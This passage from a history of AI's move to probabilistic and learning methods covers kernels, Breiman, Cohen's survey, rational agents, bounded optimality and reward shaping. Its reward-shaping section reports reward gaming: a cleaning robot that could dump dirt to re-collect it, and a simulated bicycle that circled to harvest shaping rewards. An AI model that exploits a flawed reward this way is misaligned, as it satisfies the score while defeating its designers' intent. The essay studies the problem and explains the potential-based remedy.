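Support vector machines and convolutional networks remained close in accuracy. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists an error of 0.56% for a support vector machine from 2002 and 0.4% for a convolutional network from 2003, both trained with distorted digits. Researchers had used the same 10,000 test images so heavily that their methods might have suited only those images. In 2019 Yadav and Bottou checked this in *Cold Case* with 50,000 previously unreleased test digits, and found that the published error rates were slightly off but the ranking of the methods was broadly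 reliable.

### From neural networks to kernels and graphical models

These results gave little reason to abandon neural networks. In 1996 NCR put Bell Laboratories' digit recognition into its cheque-reading machines, according to Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM. Yet many neural-network researchers moved to other methods in the late 1990s. Support vector machines had fewer settings to adjust, and training them twice with the same data and settings gave the same answer. LeCun and his colleagues admitted that it was "somewhat of a mystery" why a network with 123,300 weights generalised well from 60,000 digits. The same question later arose on a larger scale with deep learning.

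In the mid-1990s, Radford Neal, a student of the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, showed that a network with one hidden layer and suitable random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the layer grows without limit. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses a kernel to describe how similar the outputs for two inputs should be, so the result connected neural networks to kernel methods. Some researchers concluded that they could skip the network and use the kernel. Others, including Michael Jordan, turned to graphical models, the family that includes Bayesian networks.

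In 2000, the organisers of the main neural-network conference noticed that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than average to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" or "Bayesian networks" were more likely. Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt of Microsoft recalled this in the 2003 paper that reported the 0.4% error on MNIST.

### Breiman's two cultures

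Most statisticians paid little attention to these methods. Breiman had left a university post, worked as a consultant for 13 years, and then returned to find academic statistics out of touch with the problems he had met as a consultant. In 2001 he described two groups of statisticians in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Those in the first, which he thought included 98% of statisticians, assume that the data came from a particular kind of random process, such as a linear equation plus noise. They estimate the numbers in the equation and draw conclusions from them. Those in the second treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well on new data.

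Breiman argued that conclusions drawn from a model are about the model rather than nature, and may be wrong if the model fits nature badly. The usual checks often fail to reveal a bad fit. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables from 30, and many of these choices may fit the data almost equally well while leading to different explanations.

One of Breiman's examples used hepatitis data from the UCI archive, with 155 patients and 19 variables. Logistic regression predicted which patients would die with an error of 17.4%. Breiman's random forest, a vote among many decision trees grown on random samples of the patients and variables, had an error of 12.3%. The two methods also identified different variables as important. The difference in error is about eight patients, so the example is only weak evidence for Breiman's argument.

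David Cox, one of Britain's leading statisticians, replied that research should begin with a question, not with data. He accepted that an algorithm might be best for prediction under stable conditions. But estimating how many cancers a 10% cut in medical X-rays would prevent involves conditions that differ from those in the data, and understanding the process helps with this. Bradley Efron of Stanford thought the paper seemed to favour "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He warned that new methods always look better than old ones and that complicated methods are harder to criticise. He also pointed out that most statistical studies aim to identify causes, which takes more than prediction.

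Cox's X-ray question shows the limit of Breiman's standard. A held-out test and Valiant's definition both measure accuracy on cases similar to those already collected, and a model that is accurate on these cases can still be wrong about the effect of an intervention. Breiman's criticism still applied to statisticians who drew causal conclusions from a model they had never tested on new data.

### The Journal of Machine Learning Research

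By then there were enough machine learning researchers to take control of their own publishing. Leslie Kaelbling, who had helped bring POMDPs into AI, founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2000. It was free to read online, and authors kept their copyright. In October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of the older journal *Machine Learning* resigned in a public letter. They objected that its commercial publisher's subscription fees kept out many potential readers, and they supported the new journal, which soon became one of the field's leading publications.

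The signatories included Mitchell from the symbolic tradition, Hinton from neural networks, Friedman from statistics, and Barto, Sutton, Dayan and Singh from reinforcement learning. Heckerman, who had once listened to Shortliffe explain certainty factors, also signed.

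## Why the field changed

By 2000, AI researchers routinely used probability, optimisation and tests on data, which few of them had done in 1980. Participants and historians have given several reasons for the change. Companies lost money on expert systems, statistical programs did well on shared tests, computers became cheaper, and Bayesian networks made probability practical. Some researchers also demanded proper experiments, and people moved into AI from engineering, statistics and physics. These explanations overlap, but they imply different things about which areas of AI would change first and what would replace the old methods.

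### What AI researchers published in 1990

The 1990 US national AI conference published 160 papers. Cohen (1991) reviewed 150 of them in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, recording what the researchers were trying to do and how they tried to show they had done it.

Cohen found two main groups of papers. In 104 "model-centred" papers, researchers defined formal models, proved theorems about them or analysed algorithms. In 37 "system-centred" papers, they described programs that did jobs too large for a single algorithm. Eight papers did both, and one fitted neither group. Cohen associated the two groups with the neats and scruffies of earlier years.

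| What the paper contained | Share of the 150 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one example | 89% |
| Some analysis | 69% |
| Trials beyond a single example | 42% |
| A demonstration of performance | 30% |
| A hypothesis or prediction | 17% |

Formal work was therefore already common. Cohen did not count how many papers used probability, but much of the formal work he quotes concerns logic or the longest time an algorithm could take. A standard problem in this work was the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. A program assumes that facts stay true unless something changes them, so it looks for the story with the fewest changes. The gun could stay loaded and the victim die, or the gun could somehow become unloaded during the wait and the victim live. Each story has one change after the loading, so the program can't conclude that the victim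 dies. Ronald Brachman objected in a lecture at the conference that such problems contain too few facts to be a fair test, and that researchers had hardly tried their solutions on problems of a realistic size.

Researchers who built large systems tested them less than theorists tested their algorithms. Among papers that described repeated trials on a task, 91% of the model-centred ones reported how well the method performed, compared with 36% of the system-centred ones. Of the system-centred papers, 41% offered nothing beyond a single illustrative example.

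Cohen's figures are approximate. He read all the papers himself, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have classified them the same way. He left out ten papers he didn't understand or couldn't classify. He was also arguing for a research method of his own, and a survey of one conference can't show a trend. But the gap between 104 and 37 is too large for a few doubtful cases to reverse. Researchers in the 1990s therefore moved from one kind of mathematics to another, rather than simply using more of it, and they began to judge their work by measured performance.

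### The end of the expert-systems boom

If the failure of expert systems caused the change, the new methods should have appeared after the money ran out. The expert systems market began to collapse around 1987. Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, describes how investors stopped funding start-ups and AI groups inside companies lost status. University researchers found it harder to get grants, which left fewer opportunities for graduate students. However, Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that many established professors left for other parts of computer science. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply to a low around 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

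The timing does not fit well, since the pole-balancing program, Valiant's definition of learnability, the first meeting on uncertainty and Pearl's 1986 paper on Bayesian networks all date from the boom years. Conference attendance was still falling in the late 1990s, after researchers in several areas had adopted the new methods. Attendance is also an indirect measure of research, because companies sent many of their staff to conferences during the boom.

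Haigh argues that researchers became more open to new ideas once they lost faith in the old ones. This is plausible, but the collapse doesn't explain why so many of them chose probability, because statistics was only one of the things they tried. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, argued for robots that respond directly to their surroundings, as insects do, instead of planning with an internal model of the world. Other researchers worked on genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine parts of the best solutions found so far, or on "artificial life", the simulation of living systems. In a 1996 textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark named the three main approaches to AI as symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life, in which he included Brooks's robots and genetic algorithms, but he did not list probability.

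Companies kept using rules in the 1990s, building the same kind of if-then automation under the name "business logic". Meanwhile, some sponsors, including IBM and DARPA, kept paying for statistical work.

### Expert systems in the journals

Publication counts might show when researchers gave up expert systems. Borges and Cajueiro (2023), in *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning*, applied a topic model to abstracts from 25 journals and conferences. Their collection has 168,757 publications from 1986 to 2023, but they left out about 7,750 that lacked an abstract or date. The expert systems topic's share peaked at 17.42% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 1.53%.

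The choice of publications explains at least part of why the peak came in the 1990s, after the market's reported collapse in 1987. Borges and Cajueiro selected journals and conferences that are prominent today. One of them, the journal *Expert Systems with Applications*, supplies about a tenth of all the papers, starting in December 1992. The two main general AI conferences enter the collection only in 2005 and 2008, and only one journal goes back further than 1990. The figures therefore can't establish when expert systems declined in AI as a whole, but they do show that academic research on them continued long after the commercial boom.

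Hall and colleagues' count for language research is a better guide because it covers that field's main publications throughout the change. In their count, probabilistic models started becoming more common in about 1988.

### Test results, data and computing power

In speech recognition, statistical methods won tests before they spread, as would be expected if better results persuaded researchers. Government tests probably also sped up the change in language research. But IBM's statistical translation program was still losing to a rule-based one in the early 1990s, when statistical papers were already becoming more common. Bayesian networks won acceptance without regular competitions, and the comparison of the two versions of Pathfinder appeared only in 1992. The first planning competition took place in 1998, after satisfiability solvers and Graphplan had changed the field. Cohen read 150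 papers from the 1990 conference, and only 24 compared the performance of different methods.

Cheaper computers explain the change well in speech and language research, where methods that were impractical on older machines became practical on newer ones. IBM's system needed a mainframe in 1984, but according to Haigh, researchers no longer needed one by the early 1990s because the prices of processors and storage were falling quickly. Data was also hard to find at first. IBM's best source was a 100-million-word collection of legal documents that it had made machine-readable while defending itself in an antitrust case.

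Most other researchers who wrote learning programs had almost no data. Mitchell (2026) interviewed several of them in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*. Bruce Buchanan recalled that a symbolic program at Stanford had used fewer than a dozen spectra to work out rules for how one class of steroids breaks up in a mass spectrometer. The rules were good enough to publish in a chemistry journal. Geoffrey Hinton's mid-1980s neural network for family relationships was trained on 104 examples and tested on 8.

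Data and computing power explain less in other areas. The thousands of probabilities in Pathfinder came from a specialist rather than from data. GSAT used a different algorithm, not a faster computer, to solve in seconds problems that took a systematic solver hours. TD-Gammon, however, needed two weeks on a workstation, which most researchers could not have obtained a decade earlier.

Part of IBM's motive, Jelinek recalled, was to make customers need more computing power. The historian Xiaochang Li, whose work Haigh draws on, adds that the company's mainframes faced growing competition from smaller machines. Li argues more generally, in *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future* (Issues in Science and Technology), that the rise of data-driven learning was not inevitable and depended on particular assumptions and priorities. IBM's case supports this, but groups that did not sell mainframes also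 adopted these methods in the 1990s.

### Making probability practical

Heckerman thinks AI researchers accepted probability largely because Bayesian networks let them state which variables were independent, which made it practical to reason with many variables. The dates support this, since by his account critics of probability were still in the majority in the mid-1980s, and the field came to accept it over the next few years as he and others built successful systems.

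The networks themselves were older. The geneticist Sewall Wright described models of this kind in 1921, and the statistician I. J. Good later developed them further. In 1987 Heckerman and two fellow students visited Good in Virginia, and were amazed that he had reached such similar ideas decades earlier without working on AI. Heckerman also says that the main argument for using probability was complete by 1955, and suggests that it spread slowly because there was no email or social media.

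A more likely reason for the delay is that few people in AI needed large probability models before symbolic AI produced expert systems. People who built programs for medical diagnosis had to combine evidence from dozens of uncertain findings. They first tried certainty factors, but the faults in that method gave researchers a reason to look for something better, which they found in probability.

Heckerman's account is obviously biased, since he was on the winning side and calls one part of his argument "the inevitability of probability". Stuart Russell's is biased too. Haigh quotes him as saying that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps adopted a probabilistic approach "within just a few years". Russell adds that people often called this simply the "modern" approach. He co-wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which helped make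 that name familiar.

Bayesian networks can't explain the change in every part of the field. Jelinek's group at IBM had been using hidden Markov models since the 1970s, and Barto and Sutton started from psychology.

### Demands for better experiments

Early machine learning researchers had little experimental discipline. Thomas Dietterich told Mitchell that at the field's first workshop, in 1980, about thirty people gave what seemed like thirty different talks. Researchers believed that each learning problem had a right answer, usually a particular logical expression. If a program found a different rule that fitted the data equally well, they thought it had failed. They had no settled idea of testing a program on data it had not learned from.

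In a 1988 editorial in the journal *Machine Learning*, Pat Langley called for more performance testing. Cohen also wanted AI researchers to have models that predicted when a program would work well and when it would fail. He thought they ran few experiments because they had no hypotheses to test, and that benchmarks would only produce more demonstrations.

One of his examples was a study by Steven Minton and colleagues. They investigated why one neural network was so good at satisfying constraints, and used the answer to design a simpler method for scheduling space shuttle payloads. The method, called min-conflicts, starts with a complete but flawed solution. It picks a variable involved in a conflict and gives it the value that conflicts with the fewest other variables.

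Suppose each variable has k possible values and shares constraints with c others, and d variables are still wrong. The right value for a variable can conflict only with variables that are wrong, so it has at most d conflicts. If a wrong value conflicts with each of the c related variables with probability p, it has about pc conflicts. The chance of choosing a wrong value is then at most

(k − 1) e^(−2(pc − d)²/c)

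as long as d is smaller than pc. With k = 4, c = 50 and p = 0.5, the limit is less than one in a million when 5 variables are wrong, and about 5% when 15 are wrong. When 20 are wrong, the formula gives a number above 1 and so guarantees nothing. The method should therefore work well if it starts close to a solution and badly if it starts far away, which an experiment can check.

Few researchers followed this example. In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*, Drummond observed in 2006 that leading conferences and journals typically required a machine learning paper to include many tables of results and a statistical test. Yet he thought the field had ignored most of Langley's advice and adopted only the performance comparisons.

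The demand for experiments changed what researchers had to report, but it did not by itself favour probabilistic methods, since any method that scored well was acceptable. FF, for example, did best among the automatic planners in the 2000 competition without using probability or learning.

### People from other fields

In many cases, newcomers from other fields were present when the change began, as we would expect if they brought it with them. Jelinek came from information theory, Klopf from physiology and Heckerman from physics, where everyone had to know probability. Haigh mentions that the neural-network specialists in the University of Manchester's AI group in 1994 had trained in electrical engineering and physics, while a colleague with a philosophy degree from Princeton insisted that AI should stand for "automated inference".

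Researchers who changed their methods without changing fields are just as easy to find. Charniak was a symbolic researcher before he turned to statistics. Kautz and Selman kept working in logic but borrowed methods from optimisation. Pearl changed both field and methods, having trained as an electrical engineer and first made his name in AI with work on heuristic search.

Some historians question whether these methods were new. Aaron Mendon-Plasek, in work that Haigh summarises, argues that pattern recognition researchers had worked as a largely separate community since the 1950s, often in engineering schools. *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, by the historian Matthew Jones, also starts in the 1950s and describes how people in applied statistics, AI and database management came to value successful prediction above other aims. On this view, AI researchers in the 1990s were taking up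 an approach that people in neighbouring fields had used for decades.

This fits Newell's recollection that researchers who used continuous mathematics had ended up in electrical engineering by 1971. It also fits Barto's view that AI had too little contact with neighbouring fields. He gives an example from as late as the 1990s, when he tried to write down the transition probabilities for the elevator problem and realised that a simulator was enough. He admits that people in other disciplines who already optimised with simulations would have known this.

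The separation continued after the 1990s. Michael Jordan told Mitchell that machine learning researchers long resisted the idea that their field was closely related to statistics, because they thought machine learning was completely new. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

Participants tend to leave this older work out. Mitchell introduces his history by saying that people tried for fifty years to write intelligent programs by hand, and discovered only about a decade before the lecture that training them worked much better. Examples in the same lecture contradict this. They include Samuel's checkers program and a neural network, part of Dean Pomerleau's doctoral work, that steered a car for about a hundred miles. Barto says reinforcement learning did much to bring AI closer to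 control engineering and operations research. That is fair for learning and control, but researchers on constraint solving and scheduling made their own connections with operations research.

### One change or several

A single cause should have affected most areas of AI at about the same time. The dates in this table are approximate, especially those in the third column:

| Area | Early work in the new style | When it became common | Regular shared tests |
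|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | early 1970s | 1980s | from 1986 |
| Reasoning under uncertainty | 1984–1988 | about 1990 | none |
| Language processing | 1988 | 1990–1997 | from the late 1980s |
| Machine learning | 1984 | 1990s | public datasets from 1987 |
| Planning | 1992–1993 | late 1990s | from 1998 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1983–1989 | 1990s, among specialists | none |

Speech researchers changed well before the expert-systems market collapsed, and planning researchers changed well after it. The two groups also adopted different methods. Planning researchers mostly took up general solvers and automatic heuristics, and only some of them took up probability. A good theory was not enough to make a method popular. Reinforcement learning had a solid one by the mid-1990s, but Barto says it stayed on the margin of AI until relatively recently.

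The main causes differed by area. Computing power, data and government tests mattered most in speech and language. Work on reasoning under uncertainty changed mainly because researchers invented practical algorithms for a problem that expert systems had raised. Planning researchers changed because new programs quickly solved problems that the old ones could not. A new theory, public datasets and contact with statisticians all influenced machine learning researchers, and it is hard to say which mattered most. The loss of money and confidence after 1987 affected the whole field, but mainly by weakening competing approaches.

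The changes also reinforced each other, because the areas increasingly shared people and mathematics. Cheeseman defended probability in 1985 and in 1991 helped to find where the hard constraint problems are. Jordan worked on both graphical models and the convergence of Q-learning. Hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks and POMDPs are so closely related that a student who had learned speech recognition already knew much of the mathematics for medical diagnosis or robot navigation.

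## The rational agent as a common research programme, 1995 to 2012

By the mid-1990s, researchers on search, planning, probability and learning shared a good deal of mathematics but had no common account of what they were trying to build. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook provided one. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that the book took intelligent agents as its "unifying theme". It quickly became the standard undergraduate text around the world.

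### What the definition says

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) say that a rational agent "does the right thing". To make this precise, they assume someone has chosen a performance measure, which scores how well the agent does. After any sequence of percepts, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected score, given those percepts and its built-in knowledge.

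Whether an action is rational depends on its expected score, not on how it turns out. Someone who looks both ways, crosses an empty street and is hit by a door falling off an airliner has still acted rationally. Crossing without looking is irrational even if nothing happens, because looking would have raised the expected score.

AI researchers had used a different definition since the 1950s, under which an agent should take any action that it believes will certainly achieve one of its goals. This definition doesn't help a passenger decide when to leave for a flight, since no departure time makes success certain. Suppose that missing the flight costs 300 and each hour of travelling or waiting costs 10. If leaving two hours ahead works 95% of the time, its expected cost is 20 + 0.05 × 300 = 35. If leaving a day ahead works 99.9% of the time, its expected cost is 240 + 0.001 × 300 = 240.3. The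 principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost came from economics and decision theory.

Russell and Norvig described four kinds of agent, and most of AI's existing methods had a place in at least one of them:

| Kind of agent | What a taxi driver of this kind does | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Brakes when the car in front brakes | If-then rules |
| Reflex with memory | Remembers a cyclist who is now hidden behind a van | Logic, Bayesian networks |
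| Goal-based | Finds a route to the station | Search, STRIPS planning |
| Utility-based | Weighs speed against cost, comfort and danger | Decision theory, Markov decision processes |

Learning could improve any kind of agent. Even a thermostat counts as an agent of the simplest kind, so the definition excluded very little. It also didn't specify how to compute the best action.

Researchers also drifted apart despite sharing a definition. By the early 2010s, according to Haigh, they had spread across about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots, neural networks and computer vision, whereas two general conferences had once dominated. The rational agent was a common way to state problems more than a common project. But stating problems this way raised two questions that AI researchers had rarely studied formally: how long an agent should think and where its performance measure should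 come from.

### Deciding how long to think

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* criticised most AI theory for studying programs that would eventually reach the right decision, however long that took. Their example was a chess program that searches every line of play, which will find the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

Eric Horvitz, who had helped to build Pathfinder, treated computation as an action with costs and benefits of its own:

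value of computation = expected gain from a better decision − cost of the delay

Suppose a medical program ranks treatment A first. Another minute of computing has a 20% chance of showing that treatment B is better by 30 units, but a minute's delay harms the patient by 4 units. The extra minute is worth 0.2 × 30 − 4 = 2, so the program should continue. If the chance of a change then falls to 10%, the next minute is worth −1, and the program should act. This approach works best with methods that can return an answer at any time and improve it as they run. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed in 1971 that rational decisions should take into account the time and effort spent on deliberation.

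Estimating the value of a computation is also a computation. Choosing the best sequence of calculations can be harder than solving the original problem, and a program that tried to choose perfectly might never start on the problem itself.

Russell and Subramanian avoided this regress by having the designer choose a program once, in advance. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected score of program l when it runs on machine M in environments E. A bounded-optimal program is

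l* = the program l with the highest V(l, M, E), among those that M can run

An agent is therefore rational if no other program would do better than its own on the same machine. A program that meets this standard always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. With 8 megabytes of memory, the number is 2 to the power 2²⁶.

In their example, a program has three decision rules. The rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the quality of their answers is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The program must act when a deadline arrives, using the best answer it has finished. If it knew that the deadline was at 7 seconds, it should run only the slowest rule. But suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the first 10 seconds:

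| Program | Answers ready after | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 2 s | 0.16 |
| 5-second rule | 5 s | 0.25 |
| 7-second rule | 7 s | 0.21 |
| 2-second rule, then 5-second rule | 2 s and 7 s | 0.25 |
| 2-second rule, then 7-second rule | 2 s and 9 s | 0.21 |

In the fourth row, the deadline falls between seconds 2 and 7 half the time and later 30% of the time, so the expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The most accurate rule is a poor choice because it usually finishes too late. If the quickest rule had a quality of 0.3, running it before the 5-second rule would be the best program, with an expected quality of 0.30.

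Russell and Subramanian applied the method to a simulated mail sorter that has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives. They used dynamic programming to pick a sequence from 40 neural networks of different speeds. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. This advantage grew when letters arrived less regularly.

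They also showed what to do when nothing is known about the deadline. The program runs the best method for a time limit of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. A machine four times as fast makes up for the wasted work. If the deadline comes at 7 seconds, the faster machine has done 28 seconds of computing, enough to finish the first four methods, which take 15 seconds in total. The fourth method had a limit of 8 seconds, more than the 7 available.

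Bounded optimality is a better description of a good program than perfect rationality, because a real program can achieve it. But finding the best program is usually far harder than in the mail-sorting example, where the designer only had to arrange ready-made parts. Russell and Subramanian acknowledged that they had dealt only with very simple agents and that the idea might prove inadequate. An earlier, more modest approach, which weighed the benefit of each further computation against the time it would take, was easier to use.

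### The bicycle that went in circles

The definition of rationality takes the performance measure as given, but a designer can easily choose a bad one. Later editions of the textbook warn that a cleaning robot scored by the amount of dirt it collects could dump the dirt and collect it again.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A learner that is rewarded only at a distant goal may never get there by chance, so they added a reward for riding towards it. This is known as reward shaping, a term from animal training. But they didn't add a penalty for riding away, and the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected rewards on the half of each circle that took it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the other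 half.

A simplified version of the bicycle example appears in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). Every step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step towards the goal also gives a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back give 2 − 1 = 1 in total. Without discounting, repeating this forever gives more reward than reaching the goal. If each step away also carries a penalty of 3, the round trip gives 2 − 4 = −2, so the bicycle gains nothing by circling.

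Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved when such bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher closer to the goal. A move from s to s' then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with these bonuses is also optimal without them, and vice versa. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over T steps:

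Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy's total from the starting state therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same. If γ = 1, the same result requires that the task end and that the final state have a potential of zero.

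For example, suppose two neighbouring positions have potentials of 0 and 3, and γ = 0.9. Moving from the first to the second adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the reward. Moving back one period later subtracts 3, which is discounted to 2.7, so the agent gains nothing by circling.

Conversely, Ng and his co-authors proved that any bonus that depends only on the move and does not have this form changes the best policy in some decision processes. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthened this result by showing that the form is necessary even if the bonus must leave the best policy unchanged for only a much smaller set of transition probabilities.

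The operations researcher Evan Porteus had already proved a result similar to much of the theorem in 1975, as *Reward Shaping* (2023) points out, though Ng and his co-authors added the converse. As with Samuel and Bellman, AI researchers had reached a result already available in a neighbouring field.

The theorem guarantees that the learner has the right target, but not that it will learn faster. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which a designer does not have, so Ng and his co-authors used estimates. On a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In 2003 Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose first Q-values include the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the bonuses. Potential-based shaping is therefore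 another way to give a program a good first guess, as heuristic estimates do in real-time dynamic programming.

Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle eventually reached its goal, 1,000 metres away. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), they used one neural network to balance the bicycle and another to steer it.

### Working out the reward from behaviour

Some performance measures are too complicated to write down. A good driver considers speed, comfort, pedestrians and red lights, but few could say how many seconds of delay they would accept for a slightly smaller risk. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell proposed that a program could watch an expert and work out the reward the expert seems to be maximising, which they called inverse reinforcement learning.

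Let R list the reward in each state, P₁ the transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and Pₐ those under some other action a. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the expert's policy is optimal if and only if

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value function of the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires that the expert's action lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those that follow any other action.

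Many rewards satisfy the inequality. Suppose an observer sees the owner from the first section repair the worn machine, and assumes that rewards depend only on the machine's condition. The inequality then reduces to R(Good) ≥ R(Worn). Rewards of 10 and 4 fit, as do 1 and 0, or −3 and −50. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal. The shaping theorem implies the same problem on a larger scale, since adding bonuses from any potential leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

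*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* therefore adds criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. It favours a reward that makes the expert's action much better than the next-best action and is zero in most states. Linear programming, a standard tool of operations research, can find such a reward efficiently. But the researchers chose these criteria themselves, and the expert's behaviour doesn't show that they are right.

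More observations of the same kind don't help, because several rewards often fit even an unlimited amount of data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Observations under different conditions can help. If the price of a repair varied and the owner always stopped repairing the machine when the price rose above about 15, an observer could estimate how much a working machine was worth. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general result of this type for agents that choose better actions more often but not always. It requires observing behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

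In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem for programs that only need to perform as well as the expert. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from the car in front. If the program's policy produces the same expected discounted total of each feature as the expert's does, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are, so the program can match the expert without learning the weights.

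Ng and Russell's method also assumed that the expert acts optimally, which people rarely do. If drivers brake late because they are tired, the program may infer that they like braking late. Russell's work on bounded optimality gives a reason to expect such errors, because people, like programs, have limited time to think.

### A race across the desert

Robots let researchers test these ideas outside simulations. In March 2004, DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant covered 7.4 miles. In October 2005, 23 vehicles started a new 132-mile course, and five finished. Stanley, a car built by Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford, won in 6 hours and 54 minutes.

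Thrun was a leader of probabilistic robotics, in which a robot keeps a belief state for its position and surroundings, as in a POMDP. Suppose a car's own motion sensors put it 100 metres along a road, with a typical error of 2 metres, and a satellite reading puts it at 103 metres, with an error of 1 metre. The best estimate weights each reading by the inverse of its squared error. The satellite reading gets a weight of 0.8, so the estimate is 102.4 metres, with an error of about 0.9 metres. Control engineers had used this method, the Kalman filter, since 1960.

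Stanley's program searched the car's laser scans for sudden changes in the height of the ground. If the car misjudged its own tilt by one degree, flat ground 20 metres ahead would appear about 35 centimetres too high or too low and so look like an obstacle. This error could grow between scans, so the program required stronger evidence when it compared measurements taken further apart in time. The team set the numbers in this rule by having a person drive the car, with the program treating the ground the driver crossed as safe and strips to either side as obstacles. In a test, the share of safe ground wrongly marked as an obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%.

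The 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge was good evidence for handling sensor errors with probability, but weaker evidence for the rational agent as a complete design. Stanford's car, Stanley, chose its path by scoring possible manoeuvres with a formula its designers had written, and nobody tried to solve the whole race as a decision process. Carnegie Mellon's team relied more on people to prepare the route in detail beforehand, and the faster of its two cars finished only 11 minutes after Stanley.

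### Learning to fly upside down

Research on helicopter flight used more of the programme's methods. A learner can't begin with random actions, because the helicopter would crash almost immediately. In 2003 Ng and colleagues fitted a model to 339 seconds of a human pilot's flying and tested it on another 140 seconds. They then searched for a good policy in a simulator based on the model. They tested every candidate policy under the same random disturbances, so that differences in score reflected the policies rather than luck. On its first real flight, the resulting policy kept the helicopter steadier in a hover than the pilot did.

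In 2006 Abbeel, Adam Coates, Morgan Quigley and Ng had a helicopter perform flips, rolls and other stunts. The reward had 24 features, including errors in position and abrupt use of the controls. They tried inverse reinforcement learning to find the features' weights from a pilot's flight, but the weights it proposed along the way were often unsafe to fly. They ended up using the method as a guide and adjusting the weights by hand wherever the program's flying differed most from the pilot's.

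By 2008 the Stanford group's program could also learn from imperfect experts. Each loop a helicopter pilot flies is flawed in a different way. The program treated each one as a noisy record of the loop the pilot had intended. It estimated that loop using expectation-maximisation and dynamic programming, much as speech programs match recordings of different speeds. The helicopter then flew the stunts better than the pilot had.

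### Minsky, Brooks and Langley

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, was unimpressed by this kind of progress, and said in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s" because researchers had given up on common sense. Common sense includes facts that any child knows, such as that a string can pull but not push. Stanley could detect a boulder but had no other knowledge about boulders. Minsky wanted programs with a lot of everyday knowledge and many ways of thinking, so that they could switch to another when one failed.

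Minsky was right that no program of the time had common sense, and the definition of a rational agent does not provide it. But the remedy he preferred had not worked either. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which Minsky praised, had employed people since 1984 to write down everyday facts in logic. It had collected more than a million facts but had not produced a program that could reason about ordinary situations as a child does.

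Rodney Brooks objected to the models themselves. His insect-like robots ran several simple control loops at once, such as one for avoiding obstacles and one for wandering, and used the world in place of a stored description of it. Haigh reports that Brooks also complained of "a retreat into specialized subproblems". Minsky, however, dismissed as a fad the "stupid little robots" that students were building.

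iRobot, the company Brooks founded with his students, sold millions of vacuum cleaners that worked mostly by reacting to walls and furniture. This shows that a cheap machine can do useful work without a model. It doesn't count against rational agents, however. Russell and Subramanian deliberately defined an agent by what it does, and left open whether it reasons at all. On a small enough processor, a set of reflexes may be the bounded-optimal program. With more computing power, models became worthwhile, and in 2015 iRobot itself began selling a vacuum cleaner that mapped the rooms it cleaned.

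In 2011 Pat Langley, who had called for more experiments in 1988, criticised how research on machine learning had changed since then. Early researchers had studied how programs could learn to solve problems, reason and use language. Most later papers were about classification or predicting a number, tasks that had public datasets and simple scores, and few researchers still asked how people learn.

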